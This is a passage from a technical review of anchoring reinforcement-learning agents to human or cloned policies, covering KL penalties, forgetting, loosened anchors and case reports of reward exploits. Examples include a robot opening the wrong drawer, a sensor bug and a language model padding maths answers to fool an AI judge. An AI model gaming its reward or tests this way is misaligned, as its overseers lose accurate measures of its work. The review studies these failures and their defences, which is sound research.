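where o is the observation, w and b are the only numbers that training adjusts, and σ converts the result into a probability. Suppose the agent has already learned to walk home, with w at 0 and b at −3. It moves left 95% of the time, including on the way out, so it has to learn to move right before it can reach the apple. If c is small, training does this mainly by raising b. By the time b reaches 3, the agent moves right 95% of the time on the way home too. It had no chance to correct this, because it had not yet reached the apple. The farther away the apple, the worse the forgetting.

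Wołczyk and colleagues found the same pattern in three much harder tasks. In those tasks, they compared their two forward KL penalties, one applied in stored states (replay) and the other in states the agent visits (distillation), with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the network's weights. Its penalty is Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,pre)², where θ_i is a weight, θ_i,pre is its value before fine-tuning, and F_i is larger for weights that strongly affect the old policy's choices.

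The first task was NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons. The starting policy was a clone of AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, so the anchor was human only in that people wrote the bot's rules. The clone rarely left the first level, so early fine-tuning gave it little practice on deeper levels.

| Training | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Clone, before reinforcement learning | 5,218 |
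| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 647 |
| The same, with weight protection | 3,976 |
| The same, with replay | 7,610 |
| The same, with distillation | 10,588 |

Plain reinforcement learning destroyed most of the clone's ability, while distillation doubled its score. To check that forgetting was responsible, the researchers loaded 200 saved games in which AutoAscend had just reached level 4 and let the agents play on. Agents trained with replay or distillation consistently played better from that point than those trained with plain fine-tuning.

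Distillation did less than replay to preserve the agent's skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle found deeper in the dungeon. Solving the puzzle earns no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. With distillation, the agent gets no training on the puzzle until it reaches it, while replay trains the agent on the solution from the start.

The NetHack score is an imperfect proxy for skill, since expert players can finish the game with low scores, but the unpenalised agent was not exploiting it, because its score fell. The distilled agent also went deeper into the dungeon, survived longer and collected more gold. These results suggest that distillation helped by preserving skills rather than by preventing exploits. However, the researchers also turned off the entropy bonus when they used a retention method, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect.

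### When the usual penalty fails and replay works

The other two tasks began with stages that were new to the pretrained agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked rooms, the agent had trained only from the seventh room onwards but now had to start in the first. In the robot task, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and then push an object around a wall. The agent had trained on only the last two steps.

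Distillation failed completely in both. The old policy had never learned the opening stages, so copying it there meant copying arbitrary actions. Replay worked well because it left the agent free to learn the opening while rehearsing the later stages. With replay, the robot completed all four steps 80% of the time. Plain fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch, and weight protection fell between plain fine-tuning and replay. Replay kept much of its benefit with as few as 100 stored examples.

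When Wołczyk and colleagues put the two familiar steps first, the retention methods lost their advantage, and plain fine-tuning did as well or slightly better. We would expect this if the methods work by preventing forgetting, because the agent can now practise its old skills from the start. If they work by preventing an exploit, it isn't obvious why changing the order would remove that exploit.

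The researchers had also dealt with a possible exploit in the robot task by changing the reward. An arm that receives reward at every step can collect more by delaying success, which ends the episode. They therefore gave an arm that finished early 1.5 times the reward it would have received in the remaining time. This fix did not use the pretrained policy. The later gains from replay are evidence for retention, as are the 380 Elo points that the penalty added to AlphaStar, which was rewarded only for winning.

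### Forgetting in large robot policies

Supervised training on new tasks can erase a vision-language-action model's old skills. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot reached 93% success on a new set of tasks, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%. As a remedy, the paper proposes a form of replay in which the old policy generates its own demonstrations for further training.

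Rehearsing old data does not always work. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot movements cut a model's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-answering data did not prevent the decline. Guessing would score far above 0.04%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and may not have lost the ability to recognise objects.

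Yet *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that such models resist forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing tests overestimate this resistance and finds severe forgetting when a model trains on one set of real-world demonstrations after another.

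Parameter merging protects old skills after training has finished. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, cloned 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard, or 100 of putting plates in a rack, then averaged the network's weights from before and after:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

An α of 0.5 usually worked well on the real robot. With unfamiliar objects, positions or surroundings, ordinary fine-tuning methods averaged 30 to 50% success. The merged policies scored more than 60% with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. They also matched the original policy on a set of 44 other tests. The scores on the new tasks came from only ten attempts per setting, with partial credit, so small differences mean little.

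This experiment used no reward, so it is evidence only for retention. Merging after reinforcement learning might weaken an exploit, but only by weakening everything the agent has learned, good or bad.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less anyway?

A KL penalty is less useful if reinforcement learning preserves old skills by itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on three language tasks and one robot task. In the robot task, they trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty and rewarded only success. At similar performance on the new task, it preserved much more of the old skill than supervised training did.

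Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts (it is "on-policy") and makes the successful ones more likely, whereas supervised training pulls the model towards somebody else's answers, which may be far from its own. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for language models and found that KL regularisation was not the main reason for the difference.

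Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting closely tracked the forward KL from the original model to the new one, measured on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58%. When they chose training labels that kept the KL as low as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that a forward KL penalty could reduce forgetting directly. But the rule may not be general, because *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that kept more of its old skill than a supervised one, even though its KL from the original model was larger.

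Differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to contradict the collapse in NetHack. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and the NetHack policy 33 million, and Wołczyk and colleagues tested no models above a billion. Picking up a can is also a short task, while a NetHack agent may train for a long time before it needs its later skills. And a model can forget less than it would under supervised training but still lose skills that a long task requires.

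Many robotics projects also use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) combines LoRA with on-policy reinforcement learning to teach large robot models one task after another, and describes them as natural continual learners. An explicit penalty may therefore be less necessary for preserving skills in these models than it was in Minecraft or NetHack.

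Staying close to the original model in this way does not prevent exploits. In a simplified setting with a reward of 1 or 0, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always earn the reward. Suppose a cloned robot completes the task in 30% of attempts, triggers the success detector without completing it in 10%, and earns no reward in the rest. The closest policy that always earns the reward keeps the same three-to-one ratio, so it completes the task in 75% of attempts and exploits the detector in 25%, two and a half times as often as the clone.

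### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these forgetting studies deliberately compared a correct reward with a flawed one. The traffic and insulin experiments did use flawed rewards, and the penalty prevented large losses, but they did not compare it with replay. A clearer test would train agents on each kind of reward under three conditions: no remedy, replay only, and a KL penalty in the states the agent visits.

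Minecraft would suit this test. The correct reward could be for making a diamond pickaxe and the items it requires. The flawed one could also give a point every time the agent picks up a crafting table, so that placing and retrieving the same table would earn points indefinitely. (The original reward counted only one table, which rules this out.) The researchers would score every agent on the correct reward. If the penalty both preserves skills and blocks the exploit, the scores might look like these invented ones:

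| Training reward | No remedy | Replay only | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 70 | 65 |
| Flawed | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The penalty scores 5 points lower than replay with the correct reward, but 40 points higher with the flawed one. The 45-point difference between those gaps estimates how much the penalty helps by blocking the exploit rather than by preserving skills. If it only preserved skills, its score in the bottom row would be close to replay's. Replay could even make the exploit worse, since an agent that keeps more skills may be better at exploiting the reward.

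The clone would need some ability at every stage, or the KL penalty would fail for the same reason as in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers should also set the strength of each remedy using the correct reward, so that both preserve skills about equally well before either is tested on the exploit. They could then reduce both strengths to zero and keep training. Agents trained on the correct reward should keep their skills. If the penalty had been blocking the exploit, agents trained on the flawed reward should start collecting crafting tables.

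## Experiments on loosening the anchor when the agent overtakes its teachers

A penalty for departing from the anchor can help an agent early in training but hold it back once it becomes strong. Schmitt and colleagues measured both effects on 30 tasks in 3D environments, including mazes and games of laser tag. Their teacher was a smaller agent that scored 39.7 on a scale where human performance is 100. After a billion frames of play, a student with a constant penalty weight of 1 scored 40.0, while the same network without a teacher scored 31.1. After 10 billion frames, the student had reached only 41.2, while the network without a teacher had reached 51.9.

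The formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty shows how such a plateau arises. (Schmitt and colleagues used the forward direction, whose optimum is also fixed.) Suppose people use a slow grasp 99% of the time and a faster one, which earns 1 point more, 1% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the best policy uses the faster grasp only 7% of the time, however long training lasts. An agent that always used it would gain 1 point but incur a penalty of 0.5 · ln 100, for a net score of −1.3, compared with 0.01 for the clone. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives the maximum net score as λ · ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under the anchor. Here that maximum is only 0.03. Lowering λ to 0.1 makes the agent use the faster grasp more than 99% of the time.

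### Shrinking the weight on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight as training goes on. The Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* used

λ_t = 0.2 · 0.9995^t

where t counts training updates. The half-life is ln 2 / (−ln 0.9995), or about 1,386 updates. For its comparison experiment, *PIRLNav* copied the starting weight but used a factor of 0.995, which has a half-life of 138 updates. After 1,386 updates, the first weight is 0.1 and the second is about 0.0002.

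Schmitt and colleagues compared several schedules that reduce the weight in a straight line to zero:

| Penalty weight | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
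| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Set by population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

The best schedule for loosening the penalty beat both a constant penalty and no penalty by a wide margin, but the slowest schedule left the student performing slightly worse than it would have with no teacher.

Population-based training removes the need to choose a schedule by hand. Many agents train in parallel, and each periodically compares its score with that of a randomly chosen agent. If the other agent's score is clearly better, the first agent copies its network and settings. Small random changes to the settings, including the penalty weight, keep the search going. The best agent's penalty weight fell almost to zero within 2 billion frames. When each task had its own teacher, the method also quickly dropped a teacher that had never learned its task.

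Annealing still works in recent robotics research. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, fine-tuned simulated robots with a reverse KL penalty that falls linearly to zero. Annealing gave better results than keeping the penalty fixed or leaving it out. Their analysis bounds the total reward lost over training by

T₁ · Δ + C · Σ √δ_t + (loss after the anchor is gone)

where T₁ is the number of anchored steps, Δ is how far the anchor falls short of the best policy, δ_t is the KL allowed at step t, and C is a constant that depends on the task. With a weak anchor, Δ is large and every anchored step is expensive, so the penalty should end early. With a strong anchor, it can stay longer.

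A schedule, though, changes with training time regardless of what the agent has learned. *SCAPE* (2021) argues that it is unclear how much an agent should rely on demonstrations at each point in training, and that lowering their weight uniformly doesn't stop the agent from copying their bad parts.

### Using value estimates to decide

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, made the decision separately for each demonstrated action. Their agent has a critic, Q(s,a), that estimates future reward. The cloning loss is

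L = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖² · 1[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, π(s_i))]

where a_i is what the person did in state s_i and π(s_i) is what the agent would do. The indicator, called a Q-filter, is 1 when the critic rates the human action higher and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore copies people only where their action still looks better than its own.

The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of block stacking in virtual reality and used them to train a simulated arm. Rewarded only for a complete stack, the arm stacked three blocks 99% of the time, compared with 1% for a clone. The filter sped up learning on this task but had mixed results on taller stacks. The cloning loss mattered more, since an agent trained without it never stacked four blocks.

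Other researchers have found problems with the Q-filter. *SCAPE* reports that switching the loss on and off tends to make the gradients oscillate. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), a smoothly decreasing weight beat the Q-filter in every test. The paper attributes the Q-filter's weaker results to the abrupt switching and the critic's mistakes early in training.

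Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, removed the penalty altogether. In their method, IBRL, a frozen clone and the learning agent each propose an action, and the robot takes

a* = the proposal with the higher Q(s,a)

The critic's training targets also assume the robot will choose this way in future. Removing the clone from either action selection or the training targets slowed learning, and removing it from the targets did more harm. Always taking the higher-rated proposal can leave a good action untried if its first estimate is too low, so the researchers also offer a version that chooses at random but favors the higher-rated proposal.

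When a real robot had to hang a cloth on a hook, the clone succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts and IBRL in 85%. An agent with a cloning loss and a softer form of the Q-filter succeeded in 35%. On easier simulated tasks, the filtered agent did about as well as IBRL.

IBRL is a very loose anchor. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the clone only supplies an action for the critic to pick or reject, and that no term in the agent's loss pulls it towards the clone.

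### Comparing with a learner that has no teacher

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, adjust the penalty by testing whether the teacher is helping. They train a second agent on the reward alone and compare the two:

weight on the teacher = α / (1 + m)

m ← m − η · [J(π) − J(π_R)]

J(π) is the reward of the agent with a teacher, J(π_R) is the reward of the agent without one, α is the largest weight allowed, and η is a step size. The number m can't fall below zero. When the taught agent does better, m falls and the teacher's weight rises. (The paper's pseudocode prints a plus sign in the second line, which would do the opposite, but its derivation and explanation both give a minus.)

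In the main test, a simulated hand had to turn a pen using touch alone. The teacher, another trained agent, could see exactly where the pen was and succeeded 78% of the time. A student that only imitated it reached 54%, since the teacher never needed to feel for the pen, and an agent trained on reward alone reached 47%. TGRL reached 73% and beat every fixed weight the researchers tried. It also worked with a poor teacher in a gridworld with lava, where the teacher succeeded 40% of the time and the student 65%.

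### Replacing the anchor with the improved agent

Developers of language models have revived another idea, keeping the penalty but moving the anchor. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL penalty can come to dominate training as a model improves, which shrinks the updates. To counter this, it periodically replaces the anchor with a recent copy of the model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that such resets can let a model keep improving until it reaches the optimum, if each round of training is accurate enough.

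The price is that the limits multiply. After one full round, the policy is proportional to τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ). The next round starts from this policy and multiplies by exp(r(a)/λ) again. After i rounds, the result is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(i · r(a)/λ)

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is the optimum for the original anchor with a weight of λ/i. The earlier exploit is worth 9 points, and people use it once in a thousand decisions. With λ fixed at 3, the agent uses it in 2% of decisions after the first round, 29% after the second and 89% after the third.

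An anchor can also drift by accident. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studied robot policies whose pretrained part keeps cloning new data during fine-tuning. When the original demonstrations were no longer available, cloning only the robot's own new experience badly damaged performance, but freezing the pretrained part prevented this.

### Loosening the anchor under a flawed reward

All these remedies depend on the reward being correct. Suppose a robot arm learns from people to put plates in a rack. A detector gives a reward of 1 once the plate is in the rack, but it doesn't check for chips. People lower the plate all the way, which takes 30 more steps. Dropping it from 30 centimetres takes 5 steps and chips it. With a discount of 0.98 per step, an accurate critic values the human action at 0.98^30, about 0.55, and the drop at 0.98^5, about 0.90. Because the human action has the lower value,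 the Q-filter switches off the cloning loss.

An unfiltered cloning loss would have limited the damage. Assume the estimated value rises by 0.012 for each centimetre of drop, and the loss is 0.001 times the squared height in centimetres. The two then balance at a height of 0.012/(2 · 0.001), or 6 centimetres. With the filter, the loss vanishes as soon as the agent lets go slightly above the rack, because the estimated value is already higher than the demonstration's. The agent can then let go from as high as 30 centimetres.

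*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin ε, so the loss switches off only when the critic rates the agent's action better by more than ε. With a margin of 0.1, the loss stays on up to about 8 centimetres, so an agent that starts from the demonstration would settle at 6 centimetres. With a margin of 0.05, the loss switches off at about 4 centimetres and the plate still ends up chipped. A larger margin is safer, but it keeps the agent copying people even when its own action is slightly better.

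The critic in this example predicts the detector's response correctly. More practice corrects a critic's errors, but not a flaw in the reward. If the critic is wrong about whether the drop will land in the rack, a few attempts will correct the prediction. If the drop does earn the reward, every attempt confirms the high value.

Mistaken value estimates can still do harm before practice corrects them. In *VGAS* (2026), a critic trained on a few demonstrations overrated actions that differed slightly from what people did. A robot model that used this critic to choose its actions succeeded 37.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% for plain cloning. In a more severe case, from *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a critic chose among actions proposed by a pretrained robot model. As the number of proposals grew, the predicted advantage of the chosen action kept rising while the actual success rate collapsed.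 The candidate actions came from pretrained policies in both papers, so choosing by estimated value can be unsafe even when an imitator proposes the actions.

The other remedies fail in the plate example in different ways. IBRL takes the drop whenever the agent proposes it, because 0.90 exceeds 0.55. In TGRL, the agent without a teacher can discover the drop first. Its reward then exceeds the taught agent's, which raises m and reduces the teacher's influence. If the gap stays at 1 and η is 0.1, m rises from 0 to 9 in 90 updates, and the teacher's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value. The two agents also share their stored experience, so the taught agent trains on the other's successful drops. Population-based training would spread the exploit even more directly, by copying whichever agent scores highest.

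Weakening the anchor on a schedule only delays the agent's adoption of exploits. For example, an exploit might gain 0.35 points and appear in one of every thousand human decisions. Under reverse KL, it becomes more likely than the human action once λ falls below 0.35/ln 999, about 0.05, which happens after about 2,750 updates on the Minecraft schedule. Under forward KL, which the Minecraft project used, it would take only about 260. With either KL, an exploit worth a tenth as much would stay suppressed for about 4,600 updates longer. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* counts it as an advantage that the agent can eventually maximise the reward "regardless of how different its behavior has to be". This is an advantage when the reward is for mining diamonds, but the same freedom lets an agent adopt any exploit in a worse reward.

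### What researchers checked after the release

Most of these experiments could not have detected an exploit, because they measured only success at the task or the training reward.

| Work | How the anchor loosens | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues | Schedule or population-based training | Score |
| Cho and colleagues | Linear decay to zero | Success rate |
| Nair and colleagues | Q-filter | Success rate and reward |
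| Hu and colleagues | Choice by estimated value | Success rate, with a few example attempts |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Comparison with an untaught learner | Success rate and reward |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Periodic replacement of the anchor | A separate "gold" reward |
| Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* | Choice by estimated value, with a permanent cloning loss | Success rate, videos and excessive force |

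Schmitt and colleagues capped each task's score at the human level so that superhuman reactions on a few tasks couldn't inflate the average. The cap applies only to scoring and doesn't change how the agent behaves.

Ackermann and colleagues tested moving anchors under a flawed reward, using language models that summarise online posts. A learned reward model supplied the training reward, and a stronger "gold" model stood in for the true reward. The gold model scored summaries from the smallest model in one family above the reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed KL penalty and 78% with periodic resets of the anchor. No fixed penalty weight matched the resets. The formula above would predict more exploitation with each reset, not less. They attribute the result to long training between resets, which steers the model towards regions where small changes to it barely affect the reward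 and where the reward model is more accurate. On a second dataset, resets did no better overall than an ordinary penalty.

In the same paper, a model was trained on school maths problems with no anchor, and another language model judged its answers to set the reward. The model learned to fill its answers with brackets and formatting tags, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a fixed KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. With a penalty on the size of the training gradient and no anchor, it rose to 67.8%. Ackermann and colleagues warn that this alternative could fail if the reward is wrong across a broad region.

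Among the robot studies, the one by Dodeja and colleagues shows most clearly how the agents behaved. Their method, Q2RL, resembles IBRL but uses a frozen value estimate for the clone's actions and keeps a weak cloning loss throughout training. On a simulated door-opening task, the clone succeeded 50% of the time and Q2RL 87%. An agent that continued from a pretrained policy without a lasting anchor reached 100%. Videos showed that this agent exploited the simulator with movements that would not be feasible on a real robot, while the Q2RL hand took hold of the handle and then opened the door.

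On a real arm, IBRL twice pressed a peg against its board so hard that the robot shut down with a fault. Q2RL had no such incidents and learned to insert the peg every time. The researchers credit both the cloning loss and the way Q2RL estimates and compares values, but they did not separate the effects of these on safety. Two incidents are also too few to establish a reliable difference.

### Keeping part of the anchor

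A designer can let the weight fall but stop before zero:

λ_t = max(λ_min, λ_0 · 0.9995^t)

If the weight on a reverse KL penalty never falls below 0.05, an action that humans take one time in a thousand stays less likely than their usual action unless it gains more than about 0.35 points over it. This permanently blocks small exploits but also equally rare inventions with the same gain.

Q2RL's results give a rough idea of how much the anchor can lower success rates. Q2RL scored 13 points lower on the door task, though the extra success there came from an exploit. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, it reached 81%, while IBRL reached 94%. Dodeja and colleagues acknowledge that the cloning loss can keep the agent from perfect success. The methods differ in other ways too, so the cloning loss may not explain the whole gap.

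A permanent limit on the states the agent visits would also catch small departures that add up, which a minimum penalty on actions can miss. But the agent has to estimate that limit with a discriminator, and in the pandemic simulator even the best penalty of this kind recovered only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

*GSBR* (2026) proposes a looser limit on actions, penalising each one by its distance from the range of what the pretrained policy might do. Inside that range there is no penalty, so the agent can drop poor human habits, but it can also use any exploits that fall there. A small step outside brings a small penalty. If people release plates from 0 to 3 centimetres above the rack, a penalty of 0.02 per centimetre beyond 3 would outweigh the gain of 0.012, and the agent would stay at 3. A penalty of 0.01 would be too small to stop it going higher, so the designer still needs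 some idea of how much reward an exploit might bring.

In population-based training and TGRL, the score that decides when to loosen the anchor does not have to be the training reward. For the plates, a person could inspect a sample for chips before each reduction in the anchor's weight. Inspecting every attempt to supply a reward would be too slow, but a schedule that halves the weight every 1,386 updates leaves time to inspect samples.

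## Case reports: exploits found by agents that had demonstrations

The CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon for points had no human demonstrations to learn from. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. They suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, because most people would try to complete the course and an agent that imitated them would do the same.

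Clark and Amodei proposed imitation in place of a reward, which would very likely have kept the boat out of the lagoon. But pure imitators rarely play better than their teachers, so researchers usually combine demonstrations with a reward. The agent then has an incentive to enter the lagoon again, and the demonstrations may not keep it out. Several agents have found exploits or similar shortcuts despite having demonstrations.

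### Road Runner

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues trained an agent called DQfD on 42 Atari games. For Road Runner, it had recordings of a human player's five games, which lasted about six minutes in total and had a best score of 20,200. DQfD averaged about 50,200, and a similar agent without demonstrations averaged about 51,700.

Hester and colleagues write that agents typically reach superhuman scores in this game with "a score exploit that differs greatly from human play". They don't describe the exploit or say outright that DQfD used it. But DQfD very probably did use it, because it scored two and a half times as much as the best human game and only 3% less than the agent without demonstrations.

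DQfD estimates the value Q(s,a) of each action and usually takes the action with the highest value. To define its imitation loss, write h for what the person did in state s, and give each action a margin m(a), which is 0 for h and 0.8 otherwise. The loss is

max_a [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s,h)

Suppose the agent values the human action at 5 and the exploit at 6. In a recorded state, the loss is (6 + 0.8) − 5 = 1.8, and training adjusts the values until the human action leads by 0.8. But like other cloning losses on recorded data, this loss has no direct effect in states the player never reached, and there the agent prefers the exploit. Keeping the demonstrations in the agent's memory permanently doesn't extend the loss to new states.

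The demonstrations helped the agent learn. DQfD scored higher than the agent without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps, and then the two were about level. Pure imitation averaged only about 8,800. Hester and colleagues judged the agents by game score, so they had no separate true reward that the exploit could lower. The behaviour was unlike human play, but that was harmful only if the designers wanted the agent to play like a person.

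### A sensor that stayed on

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) describes an exploit in a simulated task where a door stays open only while a block touches a sensor on the wall. The player has to stack two blocks so that one rests against the sensor, then walk through the door to collect an apple. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations using this method. The agent, R2D3, instead found that if it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, a bug kept the sensor on after the block had moved away.

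R2D3 has no imitation loss. It draws a small share of its training data from the demonstrations and the rest from its own experience, and uses both to estimate the value of actions. It therefore learns from the demonstrations that stacking leads to the apple, but they don't penalise other ways of reaching it.

A larger share of demonstrations made R2D3 less successful across the tasks. The researchers counted an agent as successful if it usually collected the apple, whether it stacked the blocks or tricked the sensor, so their results don't show whether more human data would have made the trick less likely.

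The demonstrations may also have helped R2D3 find the bug. Without them, the same agent earned no reward in any of the eight tasks, despite at least 10 billion steps of practice in each. In two other tasks, agents with demonstrations handled the important objects much more often, long before they could complete the task. An agent that has learned to carry blocks to a sensor is far more likely to discover a fault in the sensor than one that wanders around the room.

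### Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used human play only to choose where training games began. They recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on, the starting point moved slightly earlier, until the agent could play the whole game from the beginning.

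The agent scored 74,500. Much of its play mirrored the demonstration, but it picked up more diamonds and used a key that had reappeared, which let it proceed differently. The project's code page, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, describes the use of this key as exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. The paper says the key returns after enough time, and calls this a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. If the paper is right, the agent discovered a legitimate part of the game.

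In either case, the demonstration gave the agent no reason to avoid the key. It made situations from the human's play common in training, but from there the agent could do anything that raised its score. Salimans and Chen consider this freedom an advantage because the agent can find solutions the demonstrator did not consider.

### A learned reward, with and without continuing feedback

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained DQfD agents without access to the game score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a neural network learned a reward from these choices. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, so the researchers could use the game score as the true reward when they evaluated the agents.

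They then took a reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The researchers don't say explicitly that the new agents had demonstrations, but DQfD normally trains on them. If these agents did have demonstrations, the imitation loss had the same gap as in Road Runner. The learned rewards also tracked the score less closely over short periods than over long ones, and the agents could exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

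When feedback continued during training, the annotator saw new clips after every 100,000 steps. An exploit that became common in the agent's play would soon appear in these clips, and the annotator could rank it lower. In some runs, scores still fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, covering less than 1% of the agent's experience.

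This is good evidence that continuing feedback can correct exploits that demonstrations miss, but it did not fix every flaw in the reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to resurface. The researchers had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset by staying underwater and shooting enemies for longer. Even agents with both demonstrations and continuing feedback had this problem. They scored around 500, although the recorded human games all scored at least 56,510.

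Human feedback also introduced new flaws. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball for an easy hit on the restart. Even so, agents in Pong improved significantly with more human feedback.

The imitation loss did preserve skills. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed it, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where demonstrations were essential, but rose in Enduro, where the human player was weak.

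### Robots and driving in 2026

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The arm's starting policy came from supervised learning, though not necessarily on human demonstrations. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight camera frames whether the robot has followed the instruction.

After reinforcement learning in simulation, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong (upper) drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the researchers rewarded the robot for completing the task, success rose at least as much and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. On a real arm, training with Robometer raised the wrong-drawer rate from 8% to 24%.

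A KL penalty to the starting policy would not have solved this problem, because that policy already opened the wrong drawer fairly often. Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt of a given kind earned that kind's average score, the best policy under reverse KL with λ at 0.5 would open the wrong drawer 23% of the time. A heavier penalty would bring that rate closer to the starting policy's rate, but not below it.

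Luo and colleagues corrected the reward instead. After each simulated attempt, they put every object not named in the instruction back in its original position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned very little reward, and the wrong-drawer rate ended at 16%.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter limit, without any reinforcement learning. A frozen robot model proposes N short movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted score. No movement can become more than N times as likely as under the model alone, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

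The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator's predictions. In one task, handing over a soda, the robot succeeded in 50% of attempts when it chose among five proposed movements and in 10% when it chose among 75. With more proposals, the simulator was more likely to overrate at least one bad movement. This was one of the worst cases, and they ran it only ten times per setting. Across all 60 tasks, going from one proposal to 75 still raised the rate of safe completion from 44% to 47%, compared with 50% when the simulator was accurate.

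For driving, *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a precaution rather than an exploit that an agent found. The benchmark checks a planned path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a car could move implausibly in between without losing points. The paper's training reward therefore checks the path every second from 1 to 5 seconds.

### How the agents were tied to human play

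| Game agent | Imitation loss | Start of training | Human data kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | On recorded steps | Pre-trained on demonstrations | Yes |
| Sensor task | None | Random behaviour | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge, one demonstration | None | Games start from demonstrated states | No |
| Atari with a learned reward (standard training) | On recorded steps | Pre-trained on demonstrations | Yes |

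None of these agents was penalized for acting unlike a person in situations outside the recordings, where a new exploit is most likely to appear. The robot that learned pushcut had no such penalty either. In the traffic simulator, agents that only started as copies of the anchor blocked the on-ramp. A sufficiently strong KL penalty in the states the agents visited prevented this.

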